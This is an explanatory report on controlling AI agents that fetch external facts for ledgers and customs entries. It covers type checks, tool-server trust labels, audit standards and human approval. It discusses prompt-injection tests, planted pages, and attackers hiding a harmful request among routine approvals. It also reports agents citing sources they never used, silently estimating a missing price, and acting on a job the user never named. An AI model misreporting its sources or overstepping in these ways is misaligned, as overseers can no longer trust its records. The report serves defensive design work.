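The labels would have to come from the company's approved source list, and many would need dates. Finland's customs rate for March 2026, for example, is valid only for customs in that month. The field that the agent is filling in should determine the purpose. If the model could set the purpose itself, it could use the ECB rate in a customs entry and pass the check by describing the entry as bookkeeping.

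Purpose labels would have their own form of creep. If a model read one page labelled for customs and another labelled for bookkeeping, its output would have no permitted purpose, so the values would again have to stay sealed while ordinary software did the arithmetic. The software would also need to distinguish deriving a value from checking it. If an agent compares the ECB rate with BTV's only to check that the ECB rate is plausible, the ECB rate should remain usable for bookkeeping.

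The nearest existing example is ELBA, a system from *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026). The agent writes small programs, and a type checker examines each one before it runs. A type is a category of value, such as a date or a whole number, and the checker rejects any program that passes a function the wrong type of value.

In one case study, an agent compiles a bibliography that may contain only entries from DBLP, a computer science database. The agent can search, sort and filter the entries freely. But the function that writes to the file accepts only a special type of entry, which the agent can get only by fetching it from DBLP, so the agent can't add an entry it made up or copied from a web page.

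A company could follow the same pattern with a separate type for each kind of rate:

```
postToBooks    :: Invoice -> EcbRate       -> LedgerEntry
declareCustoms :: Invoice -> CertifiedRate -> CustomsEntry
```

Each line names a function, the two inputs it accepts and what it produces. A program that put an ECB rate into the customs function would never run. The types therefore check that a rate's origin suits its purpose, which a two-level label can't do. They don't check that the agent picked the right day's rate, just as the DBLP rule doesn't check that the agent picked the right paper. The company could add the rate's as-of date to the type or have the function compare that date with the invoice's.

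Zhou and colleagues demonstrated the DBLP rule but reported no measurements for it. Their security test used a different set of rules on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. The four models, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, resisted all the standard attacks even without rules, so the team simulated a worst case by making parts of the agent obey any planted command. In that test, up to 42% of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded without the rules, and none succeeded with them. The rules also reduced the number of completed tasks from 494–558 out of 735 to 294–351.

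### Labels from tool servers

These systems need labels on the data that tools return. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, where a tool server can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with outside systems (`openWorldHint`). If a server gives no hints, client software should assume the riskier answer for all four, though clients vary in how strictly they do so, according to the project's March 2026 blog post on the subject.

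The post advises treating anything external as a possible source of untrusted content, so a company could use `openWorldHint` to label whatever an external tool returns as untrusted (U). This is too crude for external facts, because the ECB's data service and a general web search would get the same label. The hint also describes the tool rather than the data, so ten search results from ten publishers would all be labeled the same way.

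Several proposals would go further. The most relevant, SEP-1913, comes from employees of GitHub and OpenAI and would label the returned data itself. A summary in the discussion of a related proposal, Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, lists labels for sensitive, private, outside and possibly malicious data, along with an attribution. Each item in a mixed set of search results could have its own labels. According to a draft blog post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, sensitivity could rise during a session but never fall, and attributions would accumulate. These attributions would be a useful start for purpose labels if they name the issuer and not just the website that supplied the figure.

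SEP-1913 was still a draft in April 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*. The charter sets up a group to advise on such proposals and lists whether to label tool responses at all as an open question. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog for the current specification, dated 28 July, includes no trust label for returned data. The next version is due on 30 March 2027. The project's schedule, announced in November, requires proposals to be final two and a half months earlier, so SEP-1913 would have to be ready by about mid-January.

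The July version added two smaller pieces of information. When a server returns a resource, such as a file, it must now indicate how long the client may reuse the copy. This requirement doesn't cover the results of tool calls, and the reuse period doesn't give the as-of date of a rate inside the copy. Servers should also identify themselves in each result, which would show who supplied a rate but not who issued it.

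The main objection to all these labels is that servers write their own. As the March post puts it, "An untrusted server can lie." The currency website that reversed the euro rate could run a server, mark its data as safe and attribute the figure to the ECB. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a hint that it couldn't trust. The protocol settled on a compromise in which every label is only a hint. Clients must treat hints as untrusted by default, and each client decides how much weight to give them based on what it knows about the server.

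That answer works for labels that call for more caution, because a client loses little by believing a server that marks its own data as possibly malicious. But a label that raises trust is useful only if it is true. The March post recommends enforcing such guarantees elsewhere, for example in the software that controls what the agent may do.

For official records, the company should therefore assign the trusted labels itself. FIDES does this with a layer of code around each tool, and Trident does it with the administrator's list of trusted sources. A company that runs both the server and the client can already add its own fields to the protocol's `_meta` section, such as the issuer, the as-of date and the permitted purposes. Ordinary client software would ignore those fields, so the company would also have to write code to check them.

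## What auditors and lawmakers require of facts taken from outside

Governments and auditors had to decide which outside sources to rely on long before companies used AI agents. A US federal agency may want to adopt someone else's engineering standard in a safety rule. An auditor may have to rely on tax rates or invoices that a company received from others. Written procedures exist for both cases, but neither mentions AI agents, so applying them to agents is an inference.

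### Incorporation by reference

A federal agency can adopt an outside standard by naming the document in its rule instead of reprinting it, and the document then has the force of law. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2018) sets out the conditions. It is part of the January 2018 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, which collects the government's permanent rules.

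Naming the document is not enough. The Director of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, must formally approve its use in a final rule. To get that approval, the agency has to:

- ask in writing at least 20 working days before it submits the rule for publication
- summarise the document in the rule's introduction and explain how people can obtain it
- put a copy on file with the Director's office
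- give the document's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number in the rule
- tell readers that following the document is a requirement.

An agency can't avoid this review by publishing first, because publishing a rule that names a document does not count as approval. The document must also be reasonably available to and usable by the people it affects.

Many of these details would belong in a provenance record too, but under the procedure a named official also decides that this document may settle this matter.

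### Fixed and self-updating references

The approval covers only one edition: "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included." This makes it a fixed reference. A self-updating reference would adopt the publisher's latest edition without further action by the agency.

The Office of the Federal Register does not explain why a rule cannot incorporate future editions of a document, but its other requirements suggest some reasons. Federal law treats an incorporated document as published only if affected people can reasonably get it and the Office's Director has approved it. Nobody would have checked either condition for an edition that did not yet exist. The agency would not have summarised the new text, and the public would have had no chance to comment on it. American lawyers also object that a self-updating reference gives lawmaking power to the publisher, often a private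 body whose members may include companies the rule regulates.

However, this can leave rules tied to outdated standards. If a safety rule adopts the 2015 edition of a standard for gas valves, and the publisher replaces it in 2024 with an edition that requires a safer design, the 2015 edition is still the law. A manufacturer may have to build to the old design for regulators and the new one for customers, and may struggle to buy a copy of the old text. To adopt the 2024 edition, the agency must publish a notice, amend the Code, file the new copy and notify the Director in writing. An agency with hundreds of such references can easily fall behind.

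Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on what the update changes. A self-updating reference to a standard can change what people have to do, while a reference to a market price usually changes only a number that people expect to move.

| Reference | What stays fixed | What can change without a new decision | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The 2015 edition of the valve standard" | The whole text | Nothing | The standard becomes outdated |
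| "The latest edition of the valve standard" | The title and publisher | The requirements | The publisher changes people's duties |
| "The London copper price on the delivery date" | The exchange and the date rule | The price | The exchange changes how it sets the price |
| Finland's customs rate for March 2026 | The rate, for one month | Nothing until April | The rate drifts away from the market |

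The US customs regulation that requires a proclaimed or certified exchange rate lets the rate change, but it limits importers to rates that an official process has produced. The regulation does not adopt a publisher's text, so it does not seem to conflict with the ban.

### Agents and editions

An agent could easily get a fixed reference wrong while doing what would normally count as careful research. Asked what the valve rule requires, it might read the rule and then download the latest edition of the standard from its publisher. That document would be authentic and current, but it would not be the edition the rule makes law. To avoid this mistake, the agent has to treat the edition cited in the rule as part of the requirement, even if the publisher's website marks that edition as superseded.

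For its own records, a company could keep the rule for choosing a source fixed and let only the value change. Its accounting rule might be "the ECB reference rate for the invoice date", with its own date and version number. The agent could then fetch a new rate every day but could not change the rule, even if a web page recommended another rate.

The federal system also separates proof that a text is unaltered from proof that it applies. The government's electronic copy of the 2018 edition carries a statement from the Government Publishing Office that nobody has altered the file since the office released it. An agent that verified this statement would know it had the real 2018 text, but would still have to find out whether that text was in force on the relevant date. The US audit rule on outside information has a similar gap.

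### The US audit rule

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. In June 2024 it added paragraph .10A to AS 1105, its standard on audit evidence. The paragraph applies to audits of fiscal years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, so it first covers the 2026 accounts of companies that use the calendar year.

Paragraph .10A deals with electronic information that a company received from an outside source and then gave to its auditor. If the auditor uses that information as evidence, the auditor has to evaluate whether it is reliable for the audit. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) reproduces the two parts of this evaluation:

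- **Part (a), understanding.** The auditor finds out where the information came from and how the company received, stored and, where applicable, processed it. This includes any changes that the company made before handing it over.
- **Part (b), testing.** The auditor either tests whether the company modified the information and what effect that had, or tests the company's controls over receiving, storing and processing it.

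A control is a step a company takes to prevent or catch errors, such as running a program that compares each exchange rate with the issuer's file. Controls also include general safeguards for computer systems, such as limits on who may change a program.

The paragraph's examples of outside information are cash receipts, shipping documents and purchase orders. An exchange rate is different from these, but the regulator's staff have since applied the paragraph to tax rates, which are much more like exchange rates.

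### The tax rate example

The PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025) includes an example in which an auditor checks the income tax expense of a company that operates in several jurisdictions. The auditor considers the risk of a significant error relatively low.

Each quarter, the company's tax manager downloads the official tax rates for every jurisdiction. Someone enters them by hand into the company's tax system, and the company later exports them to a file for the auditor. The auditor plans to use the rates in the file to recalculate the tax expense.

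As part of the ordinary audit work, the auditor compares each rate with the one on the relevant tax authority's website. This also shows whether the rates in the file are reliable, so the staff conclude that the auditor has met the aim of part (b) and needs no additional test.

An agent could replace the tax manager and the manual entry without changing the auditor's task much. The comparison would catch a mistyped rate, a rate from a planted page, and an outdated rate that the agent remembered from training. The auditor can find the error without knowing its cause.

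The example works well partly because it is usually clear who publishes a jurisdiction's tax rates. But an auditor who checks the entry for a euro invoice against the ECB's website has already assumed that the ECB rate is the right one. The guidance gives the views of PCAOB staff and is not a Board rule. It also leaves out the other requirements of AS 1105, so evidence that matches one of its examples is not necessarily good enough for the whole audit.

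### The "remote possibility" test

Under its September 2025 policy, the PCAOB won't object if the auditor skips the separate testing in part (b) after concluding that there is "no more than a remote possibility" that someone has modified the information in a way that makes it unreliable for the audit. The auditor bases this conclusion on the risk of a significant error in the account, the importance of the information to the planned audit work, and the results of certain other procedures. The auditor must still gain the understanding required by part (a).

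The PCAOB staff illustrate the test with supplier invoices. A company has many small operating expenses, spread across many suppliers who have no special relationship with it. The suppliers send invoices as PDF files, which the company stores unchanged. Any one invoice matters little to the audit. The auditor can reasonably conclude that the chance of a harmful change is "remote", which in US accounting rules means slight.

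In another example, the staff require testing. A company receives a daily feed of customer payments from its bank and converts it into a format its accounting system can store. The auditor compares all settled sales with these payments, so the data matter more, and the risk of a significant error is moderate. The auditor can either compare a selection of the payments with bank statements the auditor has already found reliable or test the controls over the feed.

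An agent that reads a web page and types a number into a ledger seems closer to the bank feed than to the stored PDF files, because it takes a value out of one document, may convert it and puts it somewhere else. The company could make its process more like the invoice example by saving the source page or data file unchanged and having ordinary software copy the rate. But the risk and importance of the figure would still affect the auditor's decision, and a rate that determines the value of thousands of invoices matters more than any single invoice.

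The test is also poorly suited to many agent errors because it addresses the risk that someone changed the information after the company received it. There may be almost no chance of that and a much larger chance that the agent chose an unsuitable page.

### What an auditor could ask about a fetched rate

Suppose an agent entered the exchange rates for a company's euro invoices, and the auditor wants to use those rates as evidence. The left column of the table summarises paragraph .10A, and the right column is an inference about what each part could mean for the agent.

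| What paragraph .10A covers | What the auditor could ask for |
|---|---|
| The source | The issuer, the exact page or file, and a saved copy with the rate's date |
| How the company received it | The agent's log of its search or query and the value that came back |
| How the company processed it | Any conversion, rounding or reversal, and the code or model that did it |
| How the company stored it | Who or what could change the rate afterwards, and a history of changes |
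| A test of the information | The issuer's own rate for the same date |
| Or a test of the controls | Proof that an independent check ran on the entries, and records of changes to the agent's model, prompt and tools |

The agent's own explanation of where it got a rate would be a poor substitute for the log, because a model can cite a source it did not use.

Testing the information should usually be easier than testing the agent as a control. A few examples can be informative about a conventional program if an auditor confirms that nobody has changed it, but an agent that runs a new search for each invoice may not repeat its mistakes.

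Small samples are therefore less reassuring. If an agent gets 2% of its rates wrong at random, an auditor who checks 25 randomly chosen entries has about a 60% chance (0.98²⁵) of finding no errors. The auditor would have to check 149 entries for a 95% chance of finding at least one. For common exchange rates, software could compare every entry, rather than a sample, with the issuer's data.

### An unaltered rate from the wrong source

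Part (b) of paragraph .10A concerns whether the company modified the information. Four entries like those in earlier examples show that this can reveal little about whether the figure belongs in the record.

| What the agent entered | Did the company change it? | Does it match the issuer's figure? | Does it suit the entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reversed ECB rate, copied from a currency website | No | No | No |
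| An ECB rate from an old copy of a rate sheet | No | Yes for the sheet's date, no for the invoice's | No |
| The ECB rate in a US customs entry | No | Yes | No |
| The New York copper price, converted from pounds to tonnes | Yes, correctly | Yes, after conversion | No, because the contract names London |

The first three figures would pass a test that checks only whether the company changed them. Even the reversed rate would pass, because the mistake came from the website. Comparing the figures with the issuer's would expose the reversed rate and the old one, but not the accurate rate that fails the customs rule or the copper price from the wrong exchange.

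This doesn't mean that paragraph .10A approves the customs entry, because the auditor must also understand the source and decide whether the information is reliable "for purposes of the audit". An auditor who learned that a company took its rates from a hobbyist's website should ask further questions. Other audit work may include recalculating the amount under the accounting rule or contract, which would reveal the wrong choice of source. But paragraph .10A does not expressly require the auditor to ask whether a contract or law names a particular source, so whether the auditor finds the error depends on that other work and on what the auditor knows.

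An auditor may also ignore small errors, because the auditor is looking for material misstatements, which are errors large enough to affect the decisions of people who use the accounts. For 20 million euros of invoices dated 21 May, using the Federal Reserve's noon rate instead of the ECB's would change the total by only 20,000 dollars. Converting the same amount at the reversed rate from 15 May would understate the total by about 6.1 million dollars. The second error is much more likely to matter in an audit, although the first could still break a customs rule or a contract.

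Many official records fall outside the scope of a financial audit. An auditor of a company's accounts might have no reason to examine the wording of a court judgment, a public register or a price list that has not yet affected sales.

### The international draft

In August 2026 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries adopt, proposed a revision of its audit evidence standard, ISA 500. Comments on the *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised), Audit Evidence* (2026) are due by 15 December 2026. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final version for the last quarter of 2027. Under the proposed timetable, it would apply to financial years beginning about 18 months after approval, or from roughly mid-2029.

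The current standard requires auditors to "consider the relevance and reliability" of information they use as evidence (quoted in KPMG's 2023 letter about an earlier draft). The new draft would require them to evaluate both. *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from Australia's auditing standard setter, the AUASB, describes the other main changes. Auditors would base the evaluation on where the information came from and on one or more of five attributes: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. They would also have to gather evidence of reliability by testing controls or by other means.

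Auditors would use their judgment to decide which attributes mattered for a particular procedure. AUASB (2026) explained in a paper for its June meeting that they would not have to evaluate all five or document their consideration of each one. This keeps the work manageable, but a later reader of the audit file might not be able to tell whether the auditor questioned a source's credibility. The IAASB is asking respondents whether they support its decision not to add specific documentation requirements.

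The draft would also remove the sentence in another standard that lets auditors accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise. This change may be smaller than it sounds, because under the replacement wording AUASB quoted in June, auditors could still treat information as authentic if authenticity was not significant to the procedure and they remained alert for warning signs.

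In *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026), New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) highlights another principle in the draft: information becomes audit evidence only after the auditor has applied audit procedures to it. This implies that an agent's citation to the ECB would not count as evidence just because it was in the ledger. The board expects the proposals to make auditors' judgments clearer, but warns that some audits may need more work and that smaller firms may bear proportionately higher costs.

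### Applying the draft to an agent

The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) describes its approach as based on principles rather than particular technologies. The same evaluation would therefore apply whether an agent, a clerk or an ordinary program fetched a rate. An appendix gives guidance on technology, but it concerns the tools auditors use to obtain evidence.

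According to AUASB, the draft would treat information that a company obtains externally and incorporates into its own information system as information produced by the company. Auditors evaluating that information would then have to consider its accuracy and completeness. An exchange rate that an agent wrote into the ledger would probably fall into this category, even though the company did not set the rate. This should prevent a company from defending a wrong ledger entry merely by citing the ECB's reputation.

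KPMG pointed out in its letter that auditors may judge information by their past experience with its source instead of examining the information itself. That is reasonable if the same bank has supplied the same feed for years. It is much less reasonable if an agent chooses its sources, because the auditor's experience would be with the ECB, but the rate might have come from somewhere else.

Auditors can traditionally expect an automated control to keep working the same way if nobody changes the program. AUASB reports that the proposed revision of ISA 330, the standard on responding to audit risks, includes guidance on how emerging technologies might affect this consistency. The guidance could be relevant to an agent that repeats a search and gets different results.

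An auditor who checked only the five attributes could miss an accurate figure from the wrong source. In a US customs entry, the ECB rate for the correct date would probably satisfy all five on an ordinary reading. It is accurate, the record can include its date and unit, it really comes from the ECB, and the ECB is a credible institution with no evident bias towards the importer. The rate's flaw is its relevance, which the draft also requires auditors to evaluate. An auditor recalculating the duty would see the mistake only by consulting the customs regulation.

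## When fetching or writing should need approval

An auditor usually sees an entry months after the agent wrote it. A company that wants to stop a bad value earlier can approve a source once for a whole class of facts, approve each fetch, or approve each entry.

These checks create very different amounts of work. Suppose a company enters 1,000 invoices in euros each month, converted at the ECB rate, and its agent fetches the rate once each working day. Approving the source takes one decision, approving the fetches takes about 21 a month, and approving the entries takes 1,000 a month. If the agent runs a new search for every invoice, approving the fetches also takes at least 1,000 decisions a month.

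### Approving a source once

A company that approves sources in advance records its decisions in its approved source list. For the earlier examples, part of the list might look like this:

| Fact | Purpose | Source | Date to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars per euro | Company's books | ECB data file | Invoice date |
| Dollars per euro | US customs entry | Certified New York rate, unless a proclaimed rate applies | Date the customs rules set |
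| Dollars per euro | Buying euros to pay a supplier | BTV's rate for customers buying euros | Time of payment |
| Copper price | Cable price list | London exchange | Date the contract sets |

Each line also needs the name of the person who approved it and the dates between which it applies.

Approving a source in advance works best when a fact recurs and someone can establish which source governs it. The approver can spend an hour reading the contract or the customs regulation, which someone reviewing a single entry rarely has time to do. Once the source is listed, ordinary software can refuse any value that didn't come from it.

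The weakness is that one bad decision affects every later entry. If someone lists the wrong rate for customs, every declaration will match the list and still be wrong. Moonwell's faulty price formula had apparently passed an approval process too. A source can also change after it is approved. A company can approve a legal text one edition at a time, as US federal agencies do, but it can't do that for a rate that changes every day. For such a rate, it has to review that line of the list whenever the issuer changes its method, and also at regular intervals in case it missed a change.

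Some products already let companies mark trusted sources, though less precisely. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators mark sites in SharePoint, its document-sharing system, as authoritative, so that its Copilot assistant gives their content priority. Topedia's *Authoritative Sites in SharePoint* (2026) notes that the mark applies to everything on a site, so an old price list would get the same priority as the current one. The setting is also either on or off, so it can't show that a rate is right for the books and wrong for customs. Microsoft offers a similar "official source" mark in Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents, and answers that draw on such a source begin with a notice.

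Security guidance usually recommends approving tools. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to restrict agents to a list of approved tools and versions, and to verify them regularly. This helps against malicious software, but an approved search tool can still return the reversed euro rate. A tool server's hints about itself also can't replace the company's own decision.

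### Approving each fetch

Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor, already asks people to approve fetches. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that a user can allow a web fetch once, allow that site for the session, or always allow it. An older mode, which Microsoft will remove in February 2027, requires two approvals, first to contact the address and then to let the agent use what came back. With the newer built-in web fetch, the user approves only the contact, according to Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*.

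Microsoft designed the second approval, which covers the response, to guard against hidden commands, but it is also the useful one for external facts. The approver can see the rate of 1.1599, its date and its unit before the agent uses them, whereas no rate is visible yet when approving contact with the ECB's website.

Reviewing fetched content before the agent acts on it is most valuable when the source is new and the content will determine what the agent does next. For example, if a planted page falsely claims that imports must use the month-end rate, a reviewer can ask why a customs rule is on an unfamiliar website.

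An agent may open ten pages to fill one field, and nine of them may never affect the record. A reviewer who has to approve all ten will be tempted to choose "always allow", which approves a source in a hurry and sets no limit on what the agent may use it for. It would be better to let the agent read freely and ask for approval only of the value it proposes to use.

### Approving each entry

The main argument for checking the entry is that reading is usually reversible and writing often is not. An agent can discard a wrong rate that it has only read, but once it has paid a supplier or filed a customs declaration at that rate, someone has to recover the money or file a correction. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from a Singapore government agency, follows this logic. It describes one arrangement in which an agent needs approval before it writes to a database or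 makes a payment, and a looser one in which it needs approval only for critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount.

One approval at this point can also cover the source, the conversion and the account. It therefore suits large or irreversible entries, where a mistake would do far more harm than the delay from even a slow review.

Some writes are easier to undo than others. A design guide from Salesforce, a business software company, recommends that developers build a named "compensation" action for writes that could leave systems inconsistent, so that the agent can reverse or flag a half-finished change. But an undo step helps only if someone notices the error, and it may not reach everything that depended on the entry. The manufacturer can correct the copper price in its list in seconds, but it can't easily withdraw quotes it has already sent to customers at the wrong price.

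This check can also come too late, because the fetched value may already have shaped other steps. In the earlier FBAR example, an agent converted a foreign account's balance the wrong way and concluded that the owner did not have to file, so there was no filing for anyone to approve.

The other weakness is that the reviewer may see too little. A request to post 115,990 dollars doesn't show where the rate came from. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes the same kind of problem with coding agents, whose approval prompts show a command but not its effect. The paper traced 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files partly to user review. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action. Some reports involved both.

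A useful request for the euro invoice would therefore include:

- the amount, the rate and the direction of quotation
- the issuer, the as-of date and a saved copy of the page or file
- the line on the approved source list that allows this source for this purpose
- the previous rate, so that a large change stands out
- anything the agent assumed, such as which date counts as the invoice date.

Ordinary software should fill in the first four wherever possible, because an agent can cite a source it never used. The reviewer also needs a way to correct the entry. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explains that Amazon's Bedrock Agents service distinguishes simple confirmation from "return of control", which lets a person change the details before the action runs. If the only options are "approve" and "reject", a busy reviewer may accept a doubtful rate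 to avoid starting again.

### What happens when people approve all day

The largest body of evidence on approval prompts comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

The gap fits the idea that people give more thought to one substantial decision than to dozens of small ones, but it doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully. Most single actions were probably harmless, as Anthropic accepts, and a plan gives people more to disagree with. To encourage careful review, a company could have the agent list the sources, dates and rules it intends to use before it starts on the month's invoices.

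Anthropic also tested how well people spot a dangerous request. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the check had allowed.

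The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is known as approval fatigue. The automated check's rate stayed the same.

These were coding commands, so the rates may not hold for facts. The testers had little to lose in a practice environment, whereas a bookkeeper might have to explain a wrong entry to an auditor. But a wrong exchange rate doesn't look dangerous, so it could be harder to catch. Anthropic was also using the study to justify replacing manual prompts with its own product. Even so, 13.6% would be worrying unless the bias were very large.

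The 89% is even less likely to carry over. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier description of the system, says the model that judged each action was not given what the agent's tools had returned, which kept hidden commands away from it. But if an agent tried to cancel a job the user had never named, the check couldn't tell whether the agent had looked up the job's number or made it up. A check built this way also couldn't tell whether 1.1599 came from the ECB, an old rate sheet or the agent's memory. For a rate, ordinary software that compares the entry with the issuer's file is a better automated check.

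Too many prompts can also lead people to remove the check. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had switched off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. Reviewers may also stop paying attention without realising it. In a preliminary study of 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants could describe letting their oversight slip but didn't necessarily notice it as it happened.

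Asking reviewers whether they are careful is therefore a poor test. IMDA recommends monitoring how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. A company could learn more by copying Anthropic's method and putting a few known errors into a batch that can't reach the live ledger.

### When people review facts with sources

In several studies, people judged factual answers, which is closer to reviewing an entry. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gave 162 people answers that an AI system had extracted from articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, a second saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation from the AI model that had produced the answers.

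The study reports how often each group judged correctly and how often it accepted the answer. Together with the 30% error rate, these figures imply roughly the following results:

| What reviewers saw | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected | Average time per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 46 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 41% | 2% | 25 seconds |

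People who saw the original text caught far more errors than the testers in Anthropic's study, but the text wasn't the only reason. They also knew that their job was to find mistakes, and mistakes were common, whereas a company's reviewer might see one bad rate among a hundred good ones.

The AI explanation made people faster and more trusting. It came from a prompt to justify the answer, so a neutral explanation might do less harm. The display mattered mainly for lists and summaries, and the three groups were about equally accurate on short answers, such as a location. An exchange rate is closer to a short answer, so showing the right paragraph may help less than the table suggests.

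In this study, reviewers were always given the right article, so they only had to decide whether it supported the answer. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed people who also had to judge whether the source was the right one. Twelve employees of a large technology company used a web-browsing agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. For six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of the six noticed, and none of those three got the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

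The team then tried showing the agent's work in different ways to 12 people, most of whom had taken part before. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited summary, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Many who missed an error said the agent's process had looked reasonable. This is a particular danger with external facts, because an agent can take sensible steps and still get the wrong rate.

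The list of assumptions seems the most promising of these displays for official records. A reviewer who reads "Assumed that the ECB rate applies" knows exactly what to question. But all three studies were small, and the tasks differed between displays. In a final test of an improved design, people found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

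A link alone is unlikely to be enough. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which adding sources made people more confident in their answers. Checking the sources helped them judge when to rely on the AI, though they still trusted it too often. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, but they rarely checked the references. Even with ChatGPT, whose references got the most attention, they clicked on only about 12%.

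People seem more likely to check evidence when it is next to the claim. *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. In its own experiment, where people could open the documents beside the claim, about two-thirds opened all of them. A company could show the relevant line of the ECB's file in the approval request, so that the reviewer doesn't have to look for it.

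### Reducing the number of approvals

The integrity labels described earlier can reduce how often an agent has to ask for approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counted the approvals that different designs would need on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks that Costa and colleagues used to test FIDES. The simplest agent asks before every consequential action. The others ask only when an action would break a rule about untrusted data. One of these, Prudentia, also knows the rules and plans its work to avoid breaking them.

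| Design, using the model o3-mini | Approvals across completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Simple labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that depends on it. If an email from outside the company contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving all ten tasks separately. For a ledger, the user could similarly endorse the day's euro rate once and let the agent use it for every invoice with that date.

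The savings were measured with an old model and without real reviewers. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every harmless request. They also acknowledge that the labels can't replace human review as a defence against ordinary mistakes, such as a misread instruction or an invented figure.

Fewer requests could also make each review better. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests and then becomes steadily less reliable. When the software sent this reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent 64% of the actions and allowed the rest automatically, that share fell to 42%. No people took part, and Turan stresses that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Anthropic's testers did get worse over a session, which makes the assumption plausible,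 though not the exact numbers.

Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one harmful request among many routine ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time when there were 50 routine actions and the software escalated most of them. Similarly, someone who wanted a company to accept a false rate could first send it a batch of small, genuine invoices.

Agents can do some of the reviewing. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance suggests requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person's approval when the stakes are high. But agreement between agents is weak evidence for an external fact if they all read the same website.

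### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule can help a company decide which entries deserve a person's time. Review pays when:

p × L × c > R

Here p is the chance that the value is bad, L is the loss if it gets through, c is the share of bad values that the reviewer catches, and R is the cost of the review.

Suppose 2% of an agent's rates are bad, a bad rate costs the company $1,000 on average, and a review takes $5 of a bookkeeper's time. The table uses the catch rates from Anthropic's testers and from the people who saw three paragraphs of the source. These catch rates come from different tasks, so they only illustrate how much the catch rate matters.

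| | Catches 13.6% | Catches 81% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving per review | $2.72 | $16.20 |
| Cost of the review | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Worth doing? | No | Yes |
| Loss at which it breaks even | About $1,840 | About $310 |

With the lower catch rate, the company would lose money on every review, and the reviewer's signature might give an auditor false confidence. Improving the approval request would be better than asking for more approvals.

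False alarms add about $1.57 to the average cost of a review if the reviewer wrongly rejects 16% of good rates and each wrong rejection costs $10 to resolve. Review is still worthwhile at the higher catch rate.

An automatic check changes the calculation more. Suppose software compares every rate with the issuer's file and stops nine out of ten bad ones. Only 0.2% of the remaining rates are bad, so even a good reviewer saves just $1.62 per entry. The company should then have people check only what the software can't, such as whether the listed source is right for the entry.

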